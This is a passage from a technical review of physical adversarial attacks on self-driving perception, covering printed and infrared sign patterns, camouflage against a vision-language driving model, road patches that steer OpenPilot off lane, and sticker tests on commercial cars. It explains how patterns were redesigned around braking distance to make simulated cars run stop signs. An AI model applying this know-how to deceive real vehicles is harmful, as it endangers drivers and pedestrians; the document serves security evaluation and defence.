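Black-box transfer attacks need patterns that also work on detectors they were not optimised against. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN at once, adjusting the weight of each detector as the optimisation ran. They also cut pieces out of the patch at random, so that its effect would not depend on one small area.

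Any patch hides part of an object, so their digital test also included plain grey, plain white and random patches as controls. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the three detectors had an average mAP of 50.5% with a white patch and 28.3% with the optimised one. This difference of about 22 points is a better measure of what the pattern adds than a comparison with uncovered objects. The optimiser had used all of the detectors except SSD, whose mAP still fell from 52.1% with the white patch to 32.1% with the optimised one. On stored images, the effect therefore transferred to at least one detector that had not been used to design the patch.

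The physical evidence is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues photographed printed images and placed patches in real scenes. They describe the success rates as high but give only example pictures, with no measured rate. The pictures compare objects with and without the optimised patch, so they do not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. The pictures show that the patch can work after printing, but not how often, or whether a better digital score leads to a better physical one.

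### Infrared light

Some cameras record near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A digital benchmark made from ordinary photographs cannot show how a sign would look under an infrared source that was absent when the photographs were taken. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues studied patterns of infrared light on traffic signs. They measured how such light changes the colours a camera records, added this effect to their simulation, and then used expectation over transformation to allow for changes in brightness and alignment.

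They report physical success rates of up to 100%, a best result rather than an average, in various lighting conditions, at varying distances and angles, and from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The study assumes that the camera has no infrared filter and that the driving system relies on cameras alone. A car with a suitable filter would record little of the pattern, even if the attack had worked well in simulation. The effect also weakens as the surrounding light gets brighter, because the infrared source has a fixed power. The researchers' calibration chart extends to about 6,000 lux, but direct sunlight can be more than ten times as bright.

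Zimmer and colleagues report success rates up to 20.47% higher than those of earlier methods. However, the methods were probably not allowed equal changes, since the team says its own places fewer limits on the pattern's shape and position. Some of the improvement may come from that freedom rather than from better optimisation. The team also developed a way to detect the infrared patterns, with an F1 score of up to 99%.

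### Camouflage and vision-language driving models

Newer driving models combine images with language to describe a scene and suggest what the car should do. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested one such model, Dolphins, by changing the surface pattern of a whole vehicle in view. They report an average success rate of 54% for this "physical" attack, compared with 7% for a digital one.

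Despite the name, the vehicle and its camouflage existed only in CARLA, so both figures come from simulation. The 7% figure appears to be an error, because the digital attack succeeded in 4% of planning tests, 2% of prediction tests and 8% of perception tests, which average 4.7%. The corresponding rates for the camouflage were 78%, 56% and 28%, which do average 54%.

The two attacks had very different limits on what they could change. The digital attack could alter every pixel in the image, but only within a tight limit on the total change. The camouflage could replace the whole surface of the vehicle, with a penalty only for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The result shows that a bold pattern on an important object can do more harm than a faint one spread over the image, but not that physical attacks work better than digital ones.

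A random pattern on the vehicle had a success rate of 0%, so looking strange was not enough to mislead the model. The best earlier camouflage method reached 24%, although it was designed to fool ordinary detectors rather than a model that produces language.

The simulated camera also looked down on the vehicle at angles of 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees. At 22.5 degrees and a distance of 5 m, it would be about 1.9 m above the point it was aimed at, higher than the cameras on most cars. Kong and colleagues found that the attack worked less well at lower angles, and that its success rate fell from 78% at 5 m to 56% at 10 m. A camera behind a windshield sees other vehicles from almost level and often from much farther away, so the average of 54% probably overstates how often the camouflage would work against it.

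## From missed detections to vehicle behaviour

Nearly all published success rates for printed patterns are component-level results, which describe the output of one model. A system-level result describes what the whole driving system does, such as whether the car stops at the line. The two can differ widely because the car acts on the tracker's list of objects rather than on each frame's detections. Whether a missed detection matters depends on the misses before and after it and on how far the car is from the sign.

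### Scattered misses and long runs

A tracker deletes a sign only after a set number of consecutive misses. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 71% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses all of a given 20 consecutive frames is 0.71²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the detector misses either all of the frames or none, because the cause lasts for the whole approach, the probability is 71%. At 20 frames a second, those frames cover one second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 13.4 m.

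Real detectors fall between these extremes. In the table's "persistent" column, the detector still misses 71% of frames overall, but 95% of misses are followed by another miss. The rows for 6 and 40 misses match the settings at which Apollo and the research tracker delete a track.

| Misses in a row | Independent | Persistent | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 55% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 27% | 71% |
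| 40 | 0.0001% | 10% | 71% |

A low miss rate does not rule out a crash, because the misses may be consecutive. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example safety case in which a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A detector that misses the car in 14 of 1,000 frames has a miss rate of 1.4% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive, but only consecutive misses cause the crash in this example.

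Standard trackers assume that missed detections are independent of one another. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) call this unrealistic, because detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one of their recordings, a lidar detector loses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs laser pulses.

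They calculate how confident a tracker should be that the car is there after those three misses, if its confidence was 99.9% beforehand. If the detector has a 5% chance of missing a real car in each frame and the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in 8,000. That is an eighth of the 0.1% probability that there was no car to begin with, so the tracker's confidence drops to 11%. If the tracker allows for short spells in which a car is undetectable, its confidence drops only to 87.5%. Allowing for persistent misses and persistent false detections improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

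Run-time monitors, which are designed to recognise when a detector has missed something, also provide indirect evidence of such patterns. In *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for a lidar detector identified failures better from a sequence of frames than from a single frame.

### Filmed stop signs and a simulated car

Whether a run of missed detections is dangerous depends on how far the car is from the sign. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. Earlier misses do no harm if the tracker has the sign on its list before the car comes within that distance; otherwise, any later detection is too late for the car to stop at the sign.

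Wang and colleagues used their films of printed stop signs, taken from 45 m to 4 m away, to test whether published attacks would make a car run the sign. They selected five combinations of attack and detector, and calculated the detection rate in each distance band from at least 400 video frames. They then simulated the drive in SVL, randomly deleting detections to match these rates. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. It approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

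The attacks' average success rates, measured as the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign, ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the car never ran the sign.

One attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 53.1% of frames on average, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 m and 20 m, just before a car travelling at 30 mph has to brake. If the tracker is already tracking the sign and misses are independent, the probability of six misses in a row in that range is less than one in a million.

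However, the tracker may not yet have a track of the sign, because YOLOv3 detected it in only 38.2% of frames between 20 m and 25 m and in none beyond that. At 20 frames a second, a car at 30 mph records about seven frames between 20 m and 15 m. Apollo needs four detections in a row to open a track, and the probability of getting them in those seven frames is 86%. Including earlier frames raises the chance of having a track in time to about 89%. An occasional violation would therefore not be surprising, even if misses were independent, and ten runs could easily contain none. In general, zero violations in ten runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

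### An attack designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. The original methods optimised a pattern over many simulated sign sizes, giving each size in pixels the same weight. But when a car moves at constant speed, the number of frames in which a sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so smaller sizes appear more often.

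For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 0.75 m sign grows from 17 to 33 pixels wide as the car moves from 45 m to 22.5 m away. That stretch is 55% of the approach from 45 m to 4 m, where the sign is 188 pixels wide. If an optimiser sampled widths uniformly from 17 to 188 pixels, only about 10% of its samples would fall in that stretch. The first change was therefore to sample widths with probability proportional to 1/s², where s is the width in pixels.

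The second change was to optimise only for distances between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds a clean sign. A pattern that has to work at every distance may work poorly at the critical ones. In a purely simulated test, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide succeeded in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels. The wider-range pattern almost always worked at 4–5 m and beyond 25 m, but hardly ever between 5 m and 20 m.

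The table compares the original and redesigned attacks, both again tested with printed signs and the simulated car. None of the original attacks in the table caused a violation. A dash means the study gives no result for that speed.

| Detector | Success, all distances | Success, critical distances | Violations after redesign at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% / – / – |
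| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% / 100% / – |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

On average, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Changing only the sampling of sizes raised it to about 20%, and changing only the range to about 28%. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

Averaged over all distances, the original attack on YOLOv2 had a slightly higher success rate than the redesigned attack on YOLOv3, at 71.2% compared with 70.4%. At 25 mph, however, the original attack caused no violations, while the redesigned attack had a 40% violation rate. The average over all distances is therefore not a reliable way to rank attacks by their effect on the car. The success rate at critical distances ranks these two correctly, at 33.1% for the original attack and 65.6% for the redesigned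 one.

### How far the null result holds

The redesign shows that the lack of violations was specific to particular patterns, and that an attacker who knows the detector and the car's braking distance can design much more effective ones. The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. When Wang and colleagues reduced the braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original YOLOv5 attack caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings.

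Some of those violations might have happened even without the pattern. A car braking that gently from 35 mph needs 36 m to stop, and YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 m and 40 m. The study gives no violation rate for clean signs under gentle braking.

The dashes in the table raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues first report no violations at any of the three speeds, with or without an attack. Their later comparison includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, which leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. YOLOv2 found the clean sign in 31.3% of frames between 15 m and 20 m and in none beyond 20 m, so a car relying on it could hardly stop in time from 30 mph. We can therefore learn little about the attack from tests at the excluded speeds.

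Deleting detections at random in the simulator probably exaggerated both the original attack's failure and the redesigned attack's success. Between 15 m and 20 m, the original attack with 90.4% detection hid the sign in about one frame in ten. If those misses all fell in the same approaches, the detector would miss the sign throughout that band in about one approach in ten. The redesigned attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in 94% of frames in the same band, and the car ran the sign every time at 30 mph. If the detections in the other 6% of frames also fell together, the car would probably stop in a few approaches. The films must contain the real order of detections and misses within each band, so replaying that order in the simulator would be a better test than random deletion.

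Wang and colleagues partly reconstructed the attacks because the original researchers did not supply their code. Their sticker attack on YOLOv2 came close to the original, with a success rate of 61.0% within 30 feet compared with 63.5%. For the attack on Faster R-CNN, they used sign images from the attack's inventors, but it succeeded only between 40 m and 45 m. They suggest that their copy of the detector differed from the one the pattern was made for. The 5.2% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well that attack works.

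All the results also come from one driving pipeline that relied on a camera to find the sign. A car that checked a map, or kept a sign in memory after one clear sighting, would be harder to fool.

The null result does not extend to pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, adding the pattern digitally to real video. With the original pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, and the redesign raised this to 82%. At 25 mph, the car never hit a pedestrian wearing the original pattern when it used YOLOv3 or YOLOv5, but at 35 mph it did so in 80% of runs with YOLOv3 and 60% with YOLOv5. The study does not report how often the car hit a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so these figures do not isolate the pattern's effect.

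### Perception error models

Deleting detections at measured rates is a simple version of a general method. A perception error model replaces the sensors and detector in a simulator with a statistical description of their mistakes. The simulator knows the true position of every object, so it doesn't need to render a camera image at all. *CoPEM* (2022) gives the definition

PEM(W) ≈ S&P(W) = W + E,

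where W is the true state of the surroundings, S&P is the combined effect of sensing and perception, and E is the error. For each condition, such as a range of distances, the model contains a probability of detection and a distribution of errors in properties such as position.

To build such a model, engineers compare a perception system's output with the known positions of objects in recorded data to measure how often it misses objects and how far it misplaces them. During a simulated drive, the model randomly determines whether each object is detected and, if so, shifts its position by a random error. The planner receives the result as if it came from a real detector. In Wang and colleagues' version, the chance of detection depends on which of the nine distance bands the object is in, and detected objects have no position error.

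*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes ordinary perception scores as a poor guide to driving decisions, and the method was partly a response to this problem. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built models of perception errors from a public driving dataset and used them to compare camera, lidar and combined systems in simulation. Their driving tests again showed limits in the standard scores.

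Researchers can check such a model by running the same drives with the real detector. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) did this in the CARLA simulator, using a small neural network trained to imitate a lidar detector's misses and position errors based on each object's position, speed and size, and how much of it was hidden.

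In one scenario, a vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a parked car. With both the real detector and its imitation, the following car braked at full force after 13.5 seconds. With perfect perception, it never used more than 9% of its braking force. With a cruder model, which never missed an object but added random errors to each object's position and speed, it used at most 38%. The late, hard braking was therefore mainly due to missed detections, and a model with only position and speed errors would not have shown the danger.

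A larger test used varied urban and motorway drives and a different lidar detector.

| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Average share of route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

The collision totals are close, but the car using the error model completed more of its routes. Relative to the share completed, it had about 8% fewer collisions than the car using the real detector. Part of the difference was due to the real detector sometimes misidentifying street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. The error model could not generate detections of objects that were not there. Sadeghi and colleagues say most such models have this limitation.

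In the braking scenario, the error model cut the total computing time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds, so engineers can run many more drives. Its errors also persist across frames to some extent, because an object mostly hidden in one frame is usually still hidden in the next. But the "real" detector received simulated lidar data, so the agreement shows that the model can stand in for the detector inside CARLA and does not show that it can predict collisions on a road.

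### A patch on the road surface

A car using automated lane centring, a driver assistance function, responds differently from one approaching a stop sign. The software estimates the lane lines in every frame and steers towards the middle of them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a grey road patch with dirt-like markings that makes the lane appear to bend.

Fooling the perception system in a single camera frame has almost no effect on the car's path. On the cars studied, the steering could turn by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next frame. At 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 mm. To leave the lane, the car has to drift 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road, so an adversarial patch must mislead the system in the same direction over many frames.

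Each steering movement also changes what the camera records next. Sato and colleagues therefore calculated the car's new position after every frame, warped the recorded road image to match it, and fed the result back to the lane software. They repeated this along the whole approach and adjusted the patch to increase the total drift. With a patch 36 m long, the attack succeeded in all their scenarios, while a pattern optimised over random views of a single frame succeeded in 50%. With a 12 m patch, the success rates were 66% and 0%.

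The main test attacked OpenPilot in 80 scenarios based on 40 recorded drives. The patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the researchers took as a driver's average reaction time. The car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. The test was closed-loop, but the patch and the car's movements were digital.

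Sato and colleagues tested the physical steps separately. They printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's real camera above them on a tripod. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 23.4 degrees in the digital design and 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, up to the brightness of an overcast midday. The digital test predicted the size of the physical error, which is rare, but this was for one patch and without a moving car.

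In the SVL simulator, a 70 m patch caused a car running OpenPilot to hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. In a physical test, a Toyota Camry travelled at 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. It hit them in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The automatic emergency braking never activated, and the collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

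In the Camry test, the researchers put no patch on the road and instead fed the lane software's false output, recorded in the simulator, directly into the car's control system. The test shows that such output can steer a real car into an obstacle despite its other safety features, but not that a full-size printed patch would produce that output when seen through a moving camera. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the whole chain at once.

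Several factors could explain the different outcomes for stop signs and lanes. A stop-sign pattern has to hide the sign until the car can no longer stop, and detectors find signs more easily as they get closer. A road patch fills much of the view just ahead of the car, and each small steering error adds to the last. Researchers also optimised the original sign patterns without a model of the car, but used one from the start for the road patch. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the contrast does not come from independent teams.

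### Closed-loop tests on small vehicles

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small robot cars, with real cameras and real steering working together. A neural network picked a target point on the road and steered towards it. Each of the ten runs per attack had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The table gives the average change in the steering value, which has no physical unit, and the loss in frame rate.

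| Condition | Steering deviation | Loss in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| Lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | None |
| Noise added to the camera image | 0.196 | 1% |
| One-step adversarial change | 0.272 | 21% |
| Repeated adversarial changes | 0.419 | 69% |
| Steering target replaced in software | 0.723 | Under 1% |

Only the projected lane lines were physical. They changed the steering about as much as the one-step digital attack, but this does not mean that one predicts the other. The digital attack could change every pixel by about 57 grey levels out of 255, while most people would overlook a change of eight. The repeated attack ran on the robot's own computer and slowed it severely, which a printed pattern would not do, so part of its effect may have come from out-of-date images.

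The robots moved at 1 to 2 m/s, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the robots left the lane or hit anything. The experiment therefore shows that perception errors changed how the robots moved, but not how dangerous those movements were. It also does not test the tracking that protected the simulated car at stop signs, because the network steers directly from each image.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used a full-size Audi Q8, but their models predicted a path without controlling the car. The attacks changed the numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby road users, rather than the camera images. They moved the final point of the predicted path by up to about 8 m. Since the car did not follow that path, the test could not show whether later predictions would have corrected the error or made it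 worse.

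## Printed attacks tested on commercial cars

Researchers had access to most of the driving software tested so far and could read a detector's output for every frame. The software in most cars on sale is secret, so a tester usually has to put an altered object in front of the car and watch what the car displays or does. For the same reason, most attacks have to be black-box transfer attacks.

### Tests on Teslas in 2019 and 2020

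Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S running 2018 software. The lab had already broken into the car's computer, so it could feed in images and read the networks' outputs. One network estimated from a camera image how likely the windshield was to be wet, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers searched for noise that would raise this score. They raised one image's score from 0.01 to 0.82 with a change that people could hardly see, and the wipers started.

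The researchers could not reproduce this noise physically because it covered the whole image. Instead, they put a television in front of the car and searched for a pattern while the camera filmed the screen. Scattered black and white dots hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A coarser texture resembling stone or water switched the wipers on.

In the lane tests, hiding a line was much harder than faking one. The patches that hid a real line were so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them, and they judged the lane recognition to be robust. But a few small stickers at an intersection created a false line, and with automatic steering on, the car followed it into the oncoming lane. The report does not give the number of runs, so the tests show that the failure can happen but not how often. In replies that Tencent Keen Security Lab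 published, Tesla said that drivers would not face a television in front of the windshield and could easily override the steering. The point about overriding the steering does not dispute the perception failure.

A year later, *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, reported tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance systems. McAfee designed stickers that made its own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign. Stickers on the same sign made the Teslas read 85 mph. McAfee then removed stickers until only a 2-inch strip of black tape remained, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the car still read 85. When the driver switched on cruise control so that it adopted the displayed limit, the car began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before it reached 85 mph.

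The laboratory classifier had needed several stickers in particular places, so it was harder to fool than the production camera. A developer who relied on it would have had false confidence in the camera. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. According to Fortune (2020), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, thought the weakness was common to the advanced systems behind self-driving cars and not specific to Tesla or Mobileye. The tests covered only one make of car, so they could not show whether she was right.

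### Four cars and thirty combinations

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, reports a much broader test. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they do not say which four of these five they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

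They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every sale by all five brands, including the untested one. Without that brand, the share is between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is. This range still assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

Car 1 recognises stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise speed limits, and Car 2 recognises both, which makes five functions to test. Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already worked physically on models they were not designed for. These were RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), the method behind the well-known stop-sign stickers; SIB, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019; and FTE, published by Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the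 attacks after consulting the inventors. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original.

The researchers designed each of the three attacks on two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested them against five functions, which gave 30 combinations. They drove the car towards a printed sign three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or just as it passes a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 control runs.

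| Attack | Substitute model | Transfer success in original paper | Car 2, stop sign | Other four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

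Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the rest never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Part of this gap arises because the earlier papers generally counted frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted approaches in which the sign never appeared on the display.

The 6.67% is also an average over five functions, only one of which ever failed. Car 2 missed the stop sign in every run with either of two patterns. An attacker who targets Car 2 needs only one pattern that works, so its owner should care about the most successful pattern rather than the average.

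The published transfer rates did not predict these results. FTE had the highest rate, and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest rate but defeated Car 2. The choice of substitute model also mattered, since RP2 worked only when designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB only when designed on YOLOv5. A tester who had tried only the YOLOv5 version of RP2 would have wrongly concluded that Car 2 resisted the attack.

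Wang and colleagues do not know why Car 2 was so vulnerable or why its speed limit function was not. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or set its accuracy separately for each type of sign. They reported the results to all four manufacturers. Because the manufacturers' names are secret, outsiders cannot check whether a later software update fixed Car 2.

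### Cars that remember a sign

While investigating the low success rate, the researchers found that some of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, showed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the sign's location. A car that keeps signs in memory should display a stop sign until it passes that location and a new speed limit just after passing it.

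Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory every time, even after a 60-second wait, while Car 1 never did. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, so Cars 2, 3 and 4 must store signs in some other way. Wang and colleagues conclude that the sign stays in memory until the car passes it, however long that takes, though the longest wait they tested was 60 seconds.

This memory of detected signs makes hiding attacks harder, because they fail if the car gets one clear view of the sign, perhaps for a second, but it makes appearing attacks easier, because the car needs to detect the fake sign only once.

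Memory cannot explain all the results, however. Car 1 resisted all six stop-sign patterns without memory, and the only car that missed a sign, Car 2, had memory. Cars 3 and 4 may have succeeded because of memory or because they had better detectors. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing each altered sign to a parked car at several distances and checking whether the car remembers it. A car that remembered the sign from only one or two distances would be relying on its memory, while one that remembered it from every distance would have a detector that resists the pattern.

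### Scores that take memory into account

Wang and colleagues turned this behaviour into two scores that other researchers can calculate without a commercial car. Suppose a car can detect an unaltered sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and must detect the sign for a time t to store it in memory. The car covers vt metres in that time, so it gets m = d/(vt) chances to store the sign. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a detection distance of 30 m and a t of one second, it gets 30/13.4, or about 2.2 chances.

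Let f₁ to f_m be the probabilities that an attack works during each of these chances. A hiding attack has to work in all of them. If they are independent, its system-level success rate is

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in all of them, so

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m).

With five chances at 50% each, the hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of approaches. The appearing attack needs only one success, so it works in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Both would succeed in 50% of frames on average. When the two attacks have equal probabilities, the appearing attack never scores lower, because succeeding every time cannot be more likely than succeeding at least once.

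Researchers usually measure success in fixed distance bands that do not match these chances. If there are n equal bands, each contains m/n chances, so the formula raises each band's success rate to the power m/n and multiplies the results. The table applies this to printed stop signs that Wang and colleagues filmed outdoors. Each attack was white-box, and the distance rows give the share of frames in which it hid the sign from the detector it targeted.

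| Distance or score | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average of the six bands | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 drops from 56.8% to 6.6% mainly because it hid the sign in only a tenth of frames between 5 m and 10 m. The 6.6% is a calculated average, not a measurement of any car. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the exact memory time, so the researchers averaged the score over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 about 15% if the car needs a full second and about 2% if it needs half a second.

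The 56.8% average also overstated the attack's success. RP2's target here was YOLOv2, which in Ningfei Wang's 2023 study of a simulated car could not detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 m. The rates of almost 100% in the two farthest bands are therefore probably weak evidence of the pattern's effect. Without those bands, the average is 35%. SysHA does not have this problem because multiplying by a rate close to 1 barely changes the result.

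System-level scores can also reverse the ranking of attacks. Against the detector they were designed for, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack when measured by frames, but at system level the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On six other detectors, the system-level rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack. A refinement of RP2's appearing attack raised its average success rate from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but the unrefined attack already scored 98.2% at system level.

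### Whether the chances are independent

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success in one stretch of road is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful because missed detections tend to cluster within an approach. If a pattern is equally likely to work for the whole approach or not at all, it still has a 50% success rate in each of the five stretches, but the hiding and appearing attacks each succeed in half of all approaches, instead of 3% and 97% respectively.

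In an intermediate case, a pattern works 90% of the time in each stretch on bright days and 10% of the time on dull ones. If half of all days are bright, the average is again 50%, but the hiding attack succeeds in about 30% of approaches, ten times the rate implied by the score.

The independence assumption matters less for RP2, because an attack that has to work in every stretch cannot succeed more often than it does in its worst one, even if the stretches are not independent. If a car can remember a sign within a 5 m band, RP2's success rate is at most about 10%. If the car has to see the sign for a full second, it travels 13.4 m in that time at 30 mph, and RP2's average success rate over the nearest 15 m is 25%. Both limits are far below 56.8%. The assumption matters most when an attack works about equally well at every distance, as in the example with five stretches.

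The score's second approximation is to treat the share of frames in which the sign is hidden as the probability that the car fails to remember it. If a car records 20 frames of a sign in one second and the pattern hides the sign in every other frame, the car detects it in ten. The manufacturer's rule determines whether ten detections are enough for the car to remember the sign, so the real probability could be close to 0% or to 100%.

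Wang and colleagues consider the SysHA scores consistent with their tests on real cars. SysHA averaged 12.6% across the three attacks and the six detectors that the attacks were not designed for, and the overall success rate on the cars was 6.67%. But the 12.6% covers only stop signs. On the cars, the attacks succeeded in two of the 12 stop-sign combinations (17%) and none of the 18 speed limit combinations. Six of the stop-sign combinations were on Car 1, which has no memory, so the score should not apply to them. Two of the other six, on Car 2, succeeded, but six combinations are too few to test the score.

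### Three runs at 5 mph in the afternoon sun

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³, which is 5% when p is 63%. An attack that fails in all three runs could therefore have a true success rate as high as 63%, at one-sided 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, an attack that succeeds in all three runs could have a true rate as low as 37%. It would take 29 runs without a success to bring the upper limit below 10%.

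Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for testing each sign only three times per car. Each run meant driving past the sign and circling back, and three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. Earlier tests of published attacks on commercial cars had tried each attack only once. The researchers also argue that the outcomes never varied, even though each approach gave the car many opportunities to detect the sign, and that standard significance tests require variation.

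The 63% limit applies even when every run gives the same result, so the consistent outcomes do not remove the uncertainty. They do suggest that the pattern and the car determined the result, rather than luck in individual runs. But the light was also nearly constant, and a combination that failed three times on a sunny afternoon might succeed consistently on a cloudy one.

FTE failed in all 30 of its runs, across ten combinations. If the runs were independent, pooling them shows with the same confidence that its average success rate over those combinations is at most about 10%, though the rate for any one of them could be higher. This is strong evidence against FTE working on commercial cars in general, at least in the version Wang and colleagues built and the conditions they tested.

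The tests took place only on the roof of a parking structure, between 1 pm and 4 pm, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Keeping the light constant made the comparison between cars fair, but the tests did not cover night, rain or low sun. The signs were also temporary, so they could not have been on any map. A stop sign at a real intersection might be harder to hide from a car that checks a map, although the researchers found no evidence that the brands they tested do so.

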